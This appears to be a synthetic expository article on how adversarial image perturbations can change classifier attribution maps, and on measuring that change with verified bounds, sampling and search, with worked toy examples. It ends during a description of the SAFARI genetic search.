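# Measuring how far adversarial perturbations can change image classifier explanations: verified bounds and random sampling

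## Image classifier explanations and how small changes to an image alter them

An image classifier assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes. Nearly all classifiers are neural networks with millions of learned weights, and reading those weights reveals very little about why one photograph was classified as "sheep" and another as "cow". Researchers have therefore built methods that explain single predictions, usually with an attribution map, an overlay that scores each pixel or region by its importance to the classifier's output. They have known since 2017 that these maps can change drastically when the image changes by an amount too small to see, even though the classifier's answer stays the same. How far a map can change for a particular classifier, image and perturbation size can, in principle, be measured. Researchers can either try many perturbations and record the largest change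 they find, or prove a limit that covers every perturbation of the allowed size.

### From class scores to attribution maps

The classifier takes an image $x$, represented as a list of pixel values, and computes a score $S_c(x)$ for every class $c$. It predicts the class with the highest score. A final softmax step usually turns the scores into probabilities, $P_c = e^{S_c} / \sum_k e^{S_k}$. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) preferred the raw scores, because lowering the scores of other classes is enough to raise a class's probability.

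Their saliency map is the simplest of the gradient methods. It takes the derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel value,

$$h(x) = \left|\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}\right|,$$

and keeps the largest value across the three colour channels. A high score marks a pixel where a tiny change would move the class score a lot. One backward pass through the network is enough to compute it.

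A gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the image, and that can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave the example of a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit for an output it plainly caused. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image $x'$, often all black, to the real one:

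$$h_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

The pixel scores then add up to the difference between the output at the image and the output at the baseline. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) proposed SmoothGrad, in the paper *SmoothGrad*, to clean up visually noisy maps. It instead adds random Gaussian noise to each of $n$ copies of the image and averages their gradient maps. They saw little improvement beyond about 50 copies.

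*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the activation maps of the last convolutional layer, each of which shows where in the image a learned feature occurs. It weights each map $A^k$ by $\alpha_k$, the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, then adds the weighted maps together and sets negative values to zero: $h = \max(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k)$. The result is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells for VGG-16 and AlexNet, but it separates classes well.

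Masking methods need no gradients. They hide parts of the image and watch the output.

- **Occlusion**, from Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covers one patch after another and records how far the class score drops.
- **RISE**, from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, multiplies the image by $N$ random masks $M_i$ and averages the masks, weighting each by the class probability $f$ that the masked image receives: $h(\lambda) \propto \sum_i f(x \odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda)$ for pixel $\lambda$.
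- **LIME**, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, greys out random sets of superpixels (contiguous patches of similar pixels) and fits a linear model to the outputs, with more weight on samples closer to the original. The coefficients are the explanation.
- **SHAP**, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gives each feature its Shapley value, a concept from game theory: the change in output when that feature joins a set of others, averaged over all such sets. The number of sets doubles with every added feature, so in practice SHAP values for images are approximations.

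### Changing the map without changing the prediction

Three norms are the main measures of the size of a perturbation $\delta$, the list of changes to an image's pixel values. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, the $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes, and the $\ell_0$ norm is the number of pixels changed. The same perturbation can have very different sizes under different norms. For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing every value by one unit gives an $\ell_\infty$ size of 1 and an $\ell_2$ size of about 388. The perturbation ball of radius $\epsilon$ is the set of all images within distance $\epsilon$ of the original under a given norm.

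Smilkov and colleagues had already noticed that gradients are unstable at this scale. They moved an image gradually towards a slightly noisy copy that looked identical to a person. The network classified every image along the way correctly, yet the derivatives for the pixel they tracked swung sharply. The first deliberate attack came from Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2019. They posed the search as an optimisation problem:

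$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(h(x),\, h(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon \ \text{ and an unchanged prediction,}$$

where $D$ is an explanation discrepancy, a number for how different two maps are. Their attack takes up to 300 small steps in the direction that increases the discrepancy, pulls the image back whenever it leaves the ball, and returns the worst image that keeps its label. One version lowers the importance of the pixels that ranked highest at the start, another pushes the map's centre of mass as far as it will go, and a third draws importance into a region the attacker has chosen.

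Most networks of the time used the ReLU function, $\max(z, 0)$, whose second derivative is zero almost everywhere, so the search had no slope to follow. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU with a smooth approximation called softplus during the search, then tested the finished image on the original network.

They ran the attacks on 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, using a small network called SqueezeNet, and on the much smaller images of the CIFAR-10 dataset. The explanations were plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that passes importance backwards through the layers relative to a reference image. As a baseline, they moved each pixel up or down by $\epsilon$ at random. At $\epsilon = 8$ (presumably out of 255, the usual range of a colour channel), even this random noise left less than 30% overlap, on average, between the 1,000 most important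 pixels before and after. The deliberate attacks changed the explanations far more. In one case, the map for a correctly classified trailer truck shifted to the cloud above it. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack, and explanations were more robust on CIFAR-10 images than on ImageNet ones.

The 30% figure is less serious than it sounds, because Ghorbani and colleagues also report that random noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps. Individual pixels changed rank while the highlighted area stayed roughly where it was, so the change in a single experiment can look large or small depending on the discrepancy one computes.

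Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the map match a target of their own choosing. Starting from an image $x$ and a target map $h^t$, they used gradient descent to find an image $x_{adv}$ that minimises

$$\|h(x_{adv}) - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x_{adv}) - g(x)\|^2 ,$$

where $g$ is the network's output and $\gamma$ sets how much weight to put on keeping that output still. A photograph of a dog could thus carry the explanation of a photograph of a cat, and in their best-known example the map spells out a sentence announcing that someone has manipulated it. They attacked six explanation methods, among them plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, on 100 random ImageNet images each, with the network VGG-16. Every image kept its classification, and the median change in the output was around 0.001. Three other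 architectures gave comparable results.

Ghorbani and colleagues fixed a perturbation radius and then searched for the largest change in the explanation within it. Dombrowski and colleagues did not set a radius, but checked afterwards that the altered images were still very similar to the originals. Their result shows that images close to ordinary photographs can have almost arbitrary explanation maps, but it does not give the largest possible change within any particular radius.

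### Why a small step can turn the gradient

Both papers trace the effect to curvature, and Dombrowski and colleagues give the more exact account. The images that give the winning class the same score as the original form a surface in the space of images, and the gradient at any point on this surface is perpendicular to it. An attacker who wants to keep the output unchanged moves along the surface. Where it is flat, the gradient's direction and the explanation map stay the same, but where it bends sharply, a small change to the image is enough to turn the gradient substantially.

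For example, a sphere of radius $r$ has curvature $1/r$, and moving a distance $s$ along its surface turns the perpendicular by $s/r$ radians. A step of 0.01 therefore turns it by about half a degree when $r = 1$ and about 57 degrees when $r = 0.01$.

Their theorem extends this to networks with softplus units. If $h$ is the gradient scaled to length one, and $p$ and $p_0$ are two nearby images on the same surface, then

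$$\|h(p) - h(p_0)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{max}|\, d(p, p_0) \;\le\; \beta\, C\, d(p, p_0).$$

Here $\lambda_{max}$ is the largest curvature in the neighbourhood, $d$ is the distance along the surface, $C$ is a constant that depends on the weights, and $\beta$ controls how closely softplus approximates ReLU. The distance along a strongly curved surface can be much longer than the straight-line distance between two images, so images that look alike may be far apart along the surface. The limit also grows with $\beta$. A true ReLU network corresponds to infinite $\beta$, so the theorem gives no finite limit for it. Its surfaces consist of flat pieces that meet at sharp edges, where the gradient jumps.

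Ghorbani and colleagues also arrive at curvature, by a different argument. To first order, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the gradient by $H\delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the score. For a linear classifier, $H$ is zero and the map does not change. They then take the simplest nonlinear model, a weighted sum $w^\top x$ passed through one nonlinear function, and show that the worst perturbation changes each importance score by a fraction proportional to $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, the radius times the sum of the absolute weights. If the weights are equal and $w$ has length one, that sum is the square root of the number of inputs, or about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a 224-by-224 one. This fits their finding that larger images are more fragile. But every score in this model changes by the same fraction, so the map only gets brighter or dimmer. Moving importance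 from one part of the image to another, such as from the truck to the cloud, takes a deeper network. The simple model's surfaces of equal score are flat, so by Dombrowski and colleagues' argument its gradient cannot change direction.

Ghorbani and colleagues point out that a saliency map correctly shows the network's local sensitivity at both the original and the perturbed image. The maps differ because this sensitivity changes quickly between the two images, so the difference does not by itself mean that the explanation methods are broken.

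These experiments used networks from the 2010s, but *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) still treats fragile attributions as an open problem and links the fragility of gradient maps to curvature. Dombrowski and colleagues had proposed computing the explanation with a low $\beta$, which made their own attacks much less effective. Mehrpanah and colleagues note that the benefit of such smoothing is unclear for vision transformers, a newer architecture that already uses smooth functions in place of ReLU. Penalising curvature makes training about four times slower. They propose training with a larger learning rate instead, but prove that the gains in robustness often don't carry over to maps built from a transformer's attention weights.

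### Bounds from below and from above

Each attack result so far consists of an image inside the ball and a measurement of how much its map changed. That measurement is a lower bound on the worst-case change, which is the largest change reachable anywhere in the ball. The worst case may be much larger, because a better search might find an image whose map changes more. The success of low-$\beta$ smoothing is subject to the same limit, since it shows only that particular attacks did badly, and a better attack might still succeed.

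A proof can give an upper bound on how far an explanation can change. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022) computes a range for each entry of the gradient that is guaranteed to contain every value an attacker could produce by altering the image within a fixed distance of the original. The true worst case cannot exceed the bound these ranges give, but it may be much smaller, because the ranges can include gradients that no image within that distance produces.

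A one-pixel classifier shows how sampling can underestimate the largest change in an explanation and a proven bound can overestimate it. Suppose the score is $S(x) = x^2/2 - x^3/3$, so the gradient explanation is $h(x) = x(1-x)$. At $x = 0.5$, the explanation is 0.25. If $x$ can move by up to 0.1, the largest change is 0.01, which occurs at both ends of the range, where the explanation is 0.24. Sampling only $x = 0.45$ gives an explanation of 0.2475, a change of just 0.0025. A simple proof can use the fact that $x$ and $1-x$ both lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so their product lies between 0.16 and 0.36 and the change is at most 0.11. This bound is valid but eleven times the true maximum, because $x$ and $1-x$ cannot both be 0.6 at once. Without the exact answer, we would know only that the largest change lies between 0.0025 and 0.11, a gap of 0.1075.

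In the verification literature, a method is sound if it never certifies something as robust when it isn't. A tester who tried only 0.45 and concluded that the explanation never moves by more than 0.005 would be wrong, so running a handful of trials is not a sound method. The quick proof is sound, but it can fail to confirm true claims. For instance, it cannot establish that the explanation never moves by more than 0.06, even though that is true.

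A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Splitting the range is one way to achieve this. For $x$ between 0.4 and 0.5, the other factor lies between 0.5 and 0.6, the product lies between 0.20 and 0.30, and the change is at most 0.05. The same holds for the other half by symmetry, so a single split proves the claim about 0.06. Wicker and colleagues use "complete" a little differently. They call their own bounds sound but not complete, meaning that the bounds hold but are not the tightest possible. Tighter bounds take more computation, and a photograph has 150,528 ranges to split, compared with one in this example.

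## Deciding what to measure

A lower bound from sampling and an upper bound from a proof enclose the worst case only if both describe the same quantity. Papers use the term "robust explanations" for at least four different properties. Even papers that agree on the property differ on how large a perturbation to allow, how to compare two explanation maps, and whether to count perturbed images that the classifier labels differently from the original.

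### Four properties with one name

Robustness usually means that the attribution map barely changes when the image changes slightly. Wicker and colleagues define it as a limit on each entry of the map. Over a set $T$ of allowed images, the largest and smallest values of the $i$-th entry must differ by at most $\delta_i$. They also distinguish untargeted attacks, which succeed if the new map differs from the original by at least a threshold $\tau$, from targeted attacks, which succeed only if the new map comes within $\tau$ of one the attacker chose in advance. A classifier may therefore resist targeted attacks at a perturbation radius where untargeted ones succeed.

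Robustness can also refer to the prediction, which holds as long as the margin is positive. *SAFARI* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) uses the loss $J(x') = \max_{i \neq y}\,(f_i(x') - f_y(x'))$, where $f_i$ is the probability of class $i$ and $y$ is the original class. This loss is the margin with its sign reversed. Its largest value in the ball is the adversarial overlap, the most by which any other class can beat the original one. *SAFARI* looks for two kinds of failure: the label holds but the map changes, or the label changes but the map stays the same, so a person checking the map sees no sign of a problem.

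A third usage treats the explanation as a set of pixels and tests whether holding them constant keeps the prediction the same, however the other pixels change. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a related score, Robustness-$S_r$, which is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the class while altering only a chosen set of pixels. A low score is good here because it means the chosen pixels control the prediction.

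Finally, an explanation may be robust in the sense that it was computed accurately. LIME draws new random samples on every call, so two runs on the same image can give coefficients that differ in size or even in sign, as Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues point out in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024). SHAP's approximations also depend on sampling, and Integrated Gradients replaces its integral with a finite sum. These errors arise even when the image doesn't change, but they distort measurements of the first property. If two runs on an unchanged image differ by 0.1, a difference of 0.1 after a perturbation is not evidence of fragility. Fixing the random seed removes the variation between runs but not the approximation error.

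### A two-pixel network with exact answers

A very small network is enough to separate these properties. It has two pixels and the score

$$f(x) = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{relu}(x_1 - x_2),$$

and the only other class has a constant score of 0.5, so the margin is $f - 0.5$. The image is $(0.5, 0.2)$ and each pixel can move by up to 0.2. The perturbation ball is therefore a square, with $x_1$ between 0.3 and 0.7 and $x_2$ between 0 and 0.4.

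Inside this square $x_1 + x_2$ is always positive, so the first relu simply passes it on. The second relu is active only when $x_1$ exceeds $x_2$. This leaves two cases:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} 2x_1 & \text{if } x_1 \ge x_2,\\ x_1 + x_2 & \text{if } x_1 < x_2. \end{cases}$$

In both cases $f$ is at least $2x_1$, and $x_1$ is at least 0.3, so $f$ never falls below 0.6 and the margin never falls below 0.1. The margin reaches this minimum at the image $(0.3, 0.2)$ and is 0.5 at the original image.

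The gradient at the original image is $(2, 0)$, which gives all the importance to the first pixel. Where $x_2$ exceeds $x_1$, the gradient is $(1, 1)$ and the two pixels matter equally. This happens only in a triangle at one corner of the square, with vertices $(0.3, 0.3)$, $(0.3, 0.4)$ and $(0.4, 0.4)$. Its area is 0.005 out of 0.16, or 1/32 of the square. The gradient jumps from one value to the other as the image crosses the line $x_1 = x_2$.

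So the prediction is robust throughout the square, but the map is not. The prediction can also change while the map stays the same. If each pixel can change by up to 0.3, the image can become $(0.2, 0.1)$. Its score is then 0.4, so the prediction changes, but its gradient is still $(2, 0)$.

Holding the highlighted pixel $x_1$ at 0.5 also guarantees the prediction, because $f$ is then at least 1 for every value of $x_2$. Holding $x_2$ at 0.2 instead does not guarantee it at radius 0.3, because $x_1$ can fall to 0.2 and lower $f$ to 0.4.

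### The ball and the prediction

The gradient changes only if $x_2$ exceeds $x_1$. Since $x_1$ starts 0.3 higher, the two pixels must move by more than 0.3 in total, so at least one must move by more than 0.15. The worst-case change is therefore zero in an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 0.1 and the full jump in one of radius 0.2. The norm also matters. The line $x_1 = x_2$ is about 0.21 away in $\ell_2$ distance, so an $\ell_2$ ball of radius 0.2 doesn't reach it and the worst-case change is zero.

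Published radii vary by more than this. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) uses an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.1 on every dataset, and *FRInGe* (2026) uses 0.02. Huang and colleagues based their radii on the distance between images of different classes, which gave 0.03 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for the face dataset CelebA. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, their main text gives 0.3, but a table in their appendix appears to give 0.1.

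A larger ball may also contain images that the classifier gets wrong. Kiourti and colleagues added uniform noise of up to 0.05 to an example image, and the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies. At 0.06 it misclassified 85%. The misclassified share depends heavily on the network. For a CIFAR-10 classifier and a radius of 0.03, Huang and colleagues estimated it at far below one in a billion. Most measurements exclude misclassified images. If a measurement includes them, its definition must also state whether the second map explains the original class or the new one.

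Kiourti and colleagues want a stricter condition. Two images can have the same label and still receive quite different scores, and they argue that a changed map is then partly the classifier's doing. They count an image $\tilde{x}$ as similar only if

$$|F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde{x})| \le \delta \quad \text{and} \quad \|\tilde{x} - x\|_2 \le \rho,$$

where $F_y$ is the raw score of the predicted class, and they average the change in the map over such images. In the two-pixel network this would remove the problem entirely. The score is 1 at the original image and at most 0.8 in the corner where the gradient differs, so a limit of $\delta = 0.1$ rules out the whole corner.

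On real networks, the saliency map can change greatly even when the output is required to stay nearly the same. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) shows two nearly indistinguishable photographs that a ResNet classifier labelled "bull mastiff" with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, but whose saliency maps were remarkably different. The attacks by Dombrowski and colleagues also changed the maps while leaving the output almost unchanged.

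Kiourti and colleagues report, in support of their score, that it ranked explanation methods in the same order on well-trained and badly trained networks. Under an older sensitivity score the order changed, and Integrated Gradients came last on the good CIFAR-10 network but fourth on the bad one. A stable ranking isn't necessarily correct, though. They also chose a large $\delta$, which in practice excluded little beyond changes of label, and they drew their images from a generative network trained on copies of the original, with no explicit limit on distance. Their score is therefore an average over a set with no stated limits, and it cannot substitute for a worst case over a ball.

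Whether the classifier's own instability should count depends on what the explanation is for. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that an engineer tracing an output back to its inputs may well want to see unstable influences, including background noise. Someone who wants to understand the phenomenon behind the data needs an explanation that shows what the classifier uses consistently.

### Comparing two maps

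Mean squared error averages the squared differences between the two maps' scores, $\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (h_i - h'_i)^2$ for $d$ pixels. Pearson correlation subtracts each map's average and measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely the remainders rise and fall together. Cosine similarity, $h^\top h' / (\|h\|\|h'\|)$, does the same without subtracting the averages. Top-$k$ overlap is the fraction of each map's $k$ highest-scoring pixels that are also in the other map's top $k$.

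These measures can disagree completely. Take a map of four pixels with scores (4, 3, 2, 1) and compare it with three altered versions:

| New map | Mean squared error | Pearson | Cosine | Top-1 overlap | Top-2 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 6, 4, 2), all scores doubled | 7.5 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| (3, 4, 2, 1), top two swapped | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.97 | 0% | 100% |
| (1, 2, 3, 4), order reversed | 5 | −1 | 0.67 | 0% | 0% |

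Doubling every score gives a larger mean squared error than reversing their order, even though a doubled map looks the same once a program rescales it for display. Cosine similarity is fairly high even for the reversed map, because all the scores are positive. Top-1 overlap falls to zero when just the top two ranks swap.

None of the four depends on where the pixels are, so moving a highlight by one pixel can count as much as moving it across the image. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows, so it is sensitive to local arrangement. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) also measures how far the map's centre of mass moves. The paper adds cosine distance to make results from different datasets easier to compare, since the range of cosine distance, unlike that of $\ell_2$ distance, doesn't depend on the number of pixels.

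There is no standard measure of how much an explanation has changed. According to *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* (2023), earlier work on training robust explanations variously used the $\ell_1$ norm, Pearson correlation and cosine similarity. *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) reports top-$k$ overlap, cosine similarity and Kendall's rank correlation, which counts how many pairs of pixels keep their order.

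Huang and colleagues compared three measures by eye on a handful of examples, which is thin evidence for preferring one in general. Pearson correlation matched the visible differences best and SSIM worst. Mean squared error tracked the differences well, but its scale varied with the image. Huang and colleagues define the discrepancy as one divided by the correlation and treat the correlation as lying between 0 and 1, but it can be negative. The reversed map in the table would score −1, which is lower than the 1 of an identical map. Taking the absolute value would make the reversed map count as unchanged.

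Pearson correlation also fails on the two-pixel network, because the map $(1, 1)$ has no variation and its correlation with $(2, 0)$ is therefore undefined. The mean squared error between the two maps is 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.71.

### Max-sensitivity and the local Lipschitz estimate

Two definitions recur throughout this literature. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's local Lipschitz estimate divides the change in the map by the size of the change in the image:

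$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} \frac{\|h(x) - h(x')\|_2}{\|x - x'\|_2}.$$

Their paper prints "argmax", which would return the image rather than the ratio. They used $\epsilon = 0.1$ and stressed that no single value is ideal, so the estimate is useful mainly for comparing explanation methods. For data such as categorical records, where small continuous changes make little sense, they took the maximum over nearby examples from the test set instead.

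Max-sensitivity, from Yeh and colleagues, leaves out the division:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x, r) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le r} \|h(x') - h(x)\|.$$

In the two-pixel network, the maps $(2, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ are $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ apart, which is the max-sensitivity at radius 0.2. The Lipschitz estimate divides this by the $\ell_2$ distance to the line where the gradient jumps, about 0.21, which gives 6.7. If the image were $(0.5, 0.49)$, much closer to the line, the max-sensitivity would still be 1.41 but the Lipschitz estimate would be 200. The estimate grows without limit as the image approaches the line, while max-sensitivity stays finite whenever the map's scores are bounded. Yeh and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer max-sensitivity for the gradients of ReLU networks.

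The inequality $\mathrm{SENS}_{\max} \le r\,\hat{L}$ holds only if the ball and the denominator use the same norm. In practice, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched an $\ell_\infty$ box but divided by $\ell_2$ distance. For the two-pixel network, this gives $0.2 \times 6.7 = 1.33$, which is less than the true $\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}$ of 1.41. Dividing by the $\ell_\infty$ distance of 0.15 instead gives an estimate of 9.4 and a valid limit of 1.89.

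Later papers use the name max-sensitivity for different calculations. Yeh and colleagues first scaled each map to length one, which changes the value for the two-pixel network from 1.41 to 0.77. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) also scales the maps but then takes the largest difference in any single entry, which gives 0.71. *FRInGe* divides by the size of the perturbation, so its "Max Sensitivity" is a Lipschitz ratio, with a value of 3.6. These three values are for the same jump at the same radius. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) keeps the original definition, without the scaling.

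An explanation can have low max-sensitivity without being good. Yeh and colleagues note that a map that is the same for every image has a max-sensitivity of zero and explains nothing. They therefore also measure infidelity, the average of $(I^\top h - (f(x) - f(x - I)))^2$ over random changes $I$ to the image $x$, where $h$ is the map and $f$ is the classifier's score. Infidelity is high when the map poorly predicts how the score responds to those changes.

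### From a number to a verdict

Calling an explanation robust requires a threshold. Huang and colleagues use two, classing maps as inconsistent if their correlation is below 0.4, consistent if it is above 0.6, and undecided in between. On CelebA, the lowest correlation they could find averaged 0.08 for an ordinary network, which fails under either threshold. For a network trained on adversarially perturbed images, it averaged 0.55, which would pass a single threshold of 0.4 but fail one of 0.6.

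They cite Akoglu's *User's guide to correlation coefficients* (2018), written for medical researchers, for these cut-offs, but it offers little support for any particular number. Akoglu shows that a correlation of 0.4 is "moderate" on a scale from psychology, "strong" on one from political science and "fair" on one from medicine, and concludes that there are no absolute rules. Those scales also describe relationships between variables such as systolic and diastolic blood pressure, not the resemblance between two pictures. Reporting the correlation itself lets readers apply their own cut-off.

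The threshold also feeds into what the final number describes. The maximum is the natural target when an attacker chooses the perturbation, since one bad image is enough. For random disturbances such as camera noise, the probability of a bad map may matter more. Huang and colleagues define it as

$$P_F(x) = \int_{B(x,r)} \mathbb{1}[x' \in F]\; q(x')\,dx',$$

where $F$ is the set of images whose maps fail the test and $q$ is the distribution of perturbations, which they take to be uniform. Vascotto and colleagues instead average a robustness score over nearby points. A safe radius reverses the question and asks how large the ball can grow before any map in it fails.

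How stable the two-pixel network appears depends on the measure. At radius 0.2, the largest change in the gradient is 1.41, but the probability of any change under uniform perturbations is 1/32 and the average change is only 0.04. The safe radius is 0.15 for the map and 0.25 for the prediction. These figures for the map count any change in the gradient as a failure. If the test instead required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, the new map would pass with a similarity of 0.71, so the probability of failure at radius 0.2 would be zero and the safe radius would be more than 0.2. With a cut-off of 0.8, the new map would fail, and the probability and safe radius would again be 1/32 and 0.15.

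## Estimating the change by random sampling and by search

Random sampling and search both give lower bounds on the worst-case change. Trying more perturbations can tighten these bounds, but how the perturbations are chosen matters far more.

### Plain random sampling

For an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\epsilon$, the procedure has four steps:

1. Classify the original image and compute its map.
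2. Change every pixel by an independent random amount, uniform between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ (or over whatever part of that range leaves a valid pixel value).
3. Classify the new image. If the label has changed, discard the image. Otherwise, compute its map and the explanation discrepancy.
4. Repeat until $N$ images remain, and report the largest discrepancy.

For an $\ell_2$ ball, step 2 is instead to draw $d$ Gaussian random numbers, divide them by their Euclidean norm, and multiply by $\epsilon u^{1/d}$, where $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The same loop can estimate the largest fall in the margin, as *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) does in a version of the explanation method EVA without the original's guarantee.

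The number of draws limits how much of the ball can produce a larger change than the one reported. Let $t$ be the discrepancy that exactly a share $p$ of the ball exceeds. One draw misses that share with probability $1-p$, and $N$ independent draws all miss it with probability $(1-p)^N$. If this is at most $b$, then with confidence $1-b$ the sampled maximum is at least $t$, and at most a share $p$ of the ball exceeds it. Solving for $N$ gives

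$$N \ge \frac{\ln b}{\ln(1-p)},$$

which is 6,905 draws for $p = b = 0.001$. After step 3 discards some images, the share refers to the part of the ball where the label holds.

Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, take this result, which requires no knowledge of how the network behaves, from a 1942 paper by the statistician Samuel Wilks. They use it to find boxes of inputs for which small control networks give a desired output. For each candidate box, they want 99.9% confidence that at most 0.5% of its volume fails to give that output. The formula requires 1,379 draws for this, and they reject the box if any draw fails. On a lunar-landing task, this check cut the measured error from 3.54% to 0.3%.

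The confidence applies to one image at a time. With $b = 0.001$ for each of 100 images, the chance that at least one of the 100 statements is false could be as high as 10%. Keeping that chance to at most 0.1% requires $b = 0.00001$ and 11,508 draws per image.

### Why the share does not limit the maximum

A small share of the ball can contain a large change. In the two-pixel network, the gradient changes only in a corner that covers 1/32 of the square. The probability that every draw misses this corner is $(31/32)^{20} = 0.53$ for 20 draws and 0.04 for 100. A tester whose 20 draws all missed would report a largest change of zero, although the true value is 1.41. The statistical statement would still be correct, because it is only that, with 95% confidence, at most 14% of the square has a different map.

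More draws reduce the size of the region they are likely to miss, but they don't limit how much the gradient can change inside it. Adding a term $K\,\mathrm{relu}(x_2 - x_1)$ to the network's score changes neither the score nor the gradient outside the corner, but it raises the jump inside to $\sqrt{2}(1+K)$, or about 141 for $K = 99$. Draws that miss the corner give identical results for the two networks. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) makes the same distinction for predictions, where sampling methods can offer probabilistic guarantees but not absolute ones.

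Common toolkits take few random samples by default. Quantus, an open-source library for evaluating explanations, uses 200 for both max-sensitivity and the local Lipschitz estimate. Captum, an explanation library for PyTorch, uses 10 for max-sensitivity. At 99.9% confidence, up to 3.4% of the ball could still give values above the maximum found with 200 samples, and up to half of the ball could with 10.

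### The effect of image size

Random perturbations become less effective as the number of pixels grows, because their effects cancel. Take a linear score $S(x) = w\sum_i x_i$ with $d$ inputs and equal weights. The largest possible fall is $dw\epsilon$, which comes from lowering every input by $\epsilon$. A uniform draw raises about half the inputs and lowers the rest, and the resulting change in the score has a standard deviation of only $w\epsilon\sqrt{d/3}$. The largest fall in a million draws is about 4.9 standard deviations, so the fraction of the true maximum that it reaches is

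$$\frac{4.9\,w\epsilon\sqrt{d/3}}{dw\epsilon} = \frac{4.9}{\sqrt{3d}} .$$

This is 10% for an MNIST digit (784 inputs), 5% for a CIFAR-10 image (3,072) and 0.7% for an ImageNet photograph (150,528). Even a trillion draws would raise the 10% to only about 15%. Moving every pixel up or down at random by the full $\epsilon$, as Ghorbani and colleagues did for their baseline, gives 17% for MNIST and 1.3% for ImageNet.

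The gradient map of a linear score never changes, but the same arithmetic applies to other scores. For $S(x) = \frac{1}{2}(\sum_i x_i)^2$, every entry of the gradient equals $\sum_i x_i$, so a million random draws again find about 10% of the largest change for 784 inputs. We can be 99.9% confident that less than 0.001% of the ball produces a change above the sampled maximum, but the true maximum is about ten times the sampled one, or about 140 times for an ImageNet photograph. Real networks have unequal weights and are nonlinear in more complicated ways, so these fractions are only a guide.

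### Search with gradients

For the linear score, one gradient computation shows whether to raise or lower each pixel, and a single step then reaches the exact maximum. Gradient-based attacks on real networks take many such steps because the best direction changes as the image changes.

Mehrpanah and colleagues use this kind of search to measure robustness. For each image they look for

$$R = \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} \left\| \frac{h(x)}{\|h(x)\|} - \frac{h(x+\delta)}{\|h(x+\delta)\|} \right\|_2 - \gamma\,\|l - l'\|_2 ,$$

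where $l$ and $l'$ are the log-probabilities of the classes before and after the perturbation, and $\gamma$ sets the penalty for changing them. Because both maps have length one, the first term equals $2\sin(\alpha/2)$, where $\alpha$ is the angle between them. It ignores changes in overall brightness and cannot exceed 2.

The maps explain the log-probability of the predicted class instead of its raw score. This makes the second derivatives non-zero even in a ReLU network, so the search can follow a slope without replacing ReLU with softplus, as earlier attacks had to. But that slope comes entirely from the softmax step and does not reflect the jumps in the gradient where a ReLU switches on or off. The search can cross such a jump only by chance, so a low $R$ can mean either that the map is stable or that the search failed.

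### Genetic search

Some explanations offer no useful gradient at all. LIME and SHAP, for example, build their maps from many masked copies of the image. Huang and colleagues designed SAFARI to work with any explanation method, using only the classifier's outputs and the finished maps. It estimates the worst case with a genetic algorithm, which starts from 1,000 random images in the ball and gives each a fitness

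$$\mathcal{F}(x') = I_c(x')\, D\big(h(x), h(x')\big),$$

where $I_c$ is 1 if the label holds and −1 if it changes. Fitter images are more likely to become parents. Each pair of parents swaps a random half of its pixels to make two children, and the algorithm then alters some of the children's pixels at random, keeping them inside the ball. After 500 generations it has evaluated 500,000 images.

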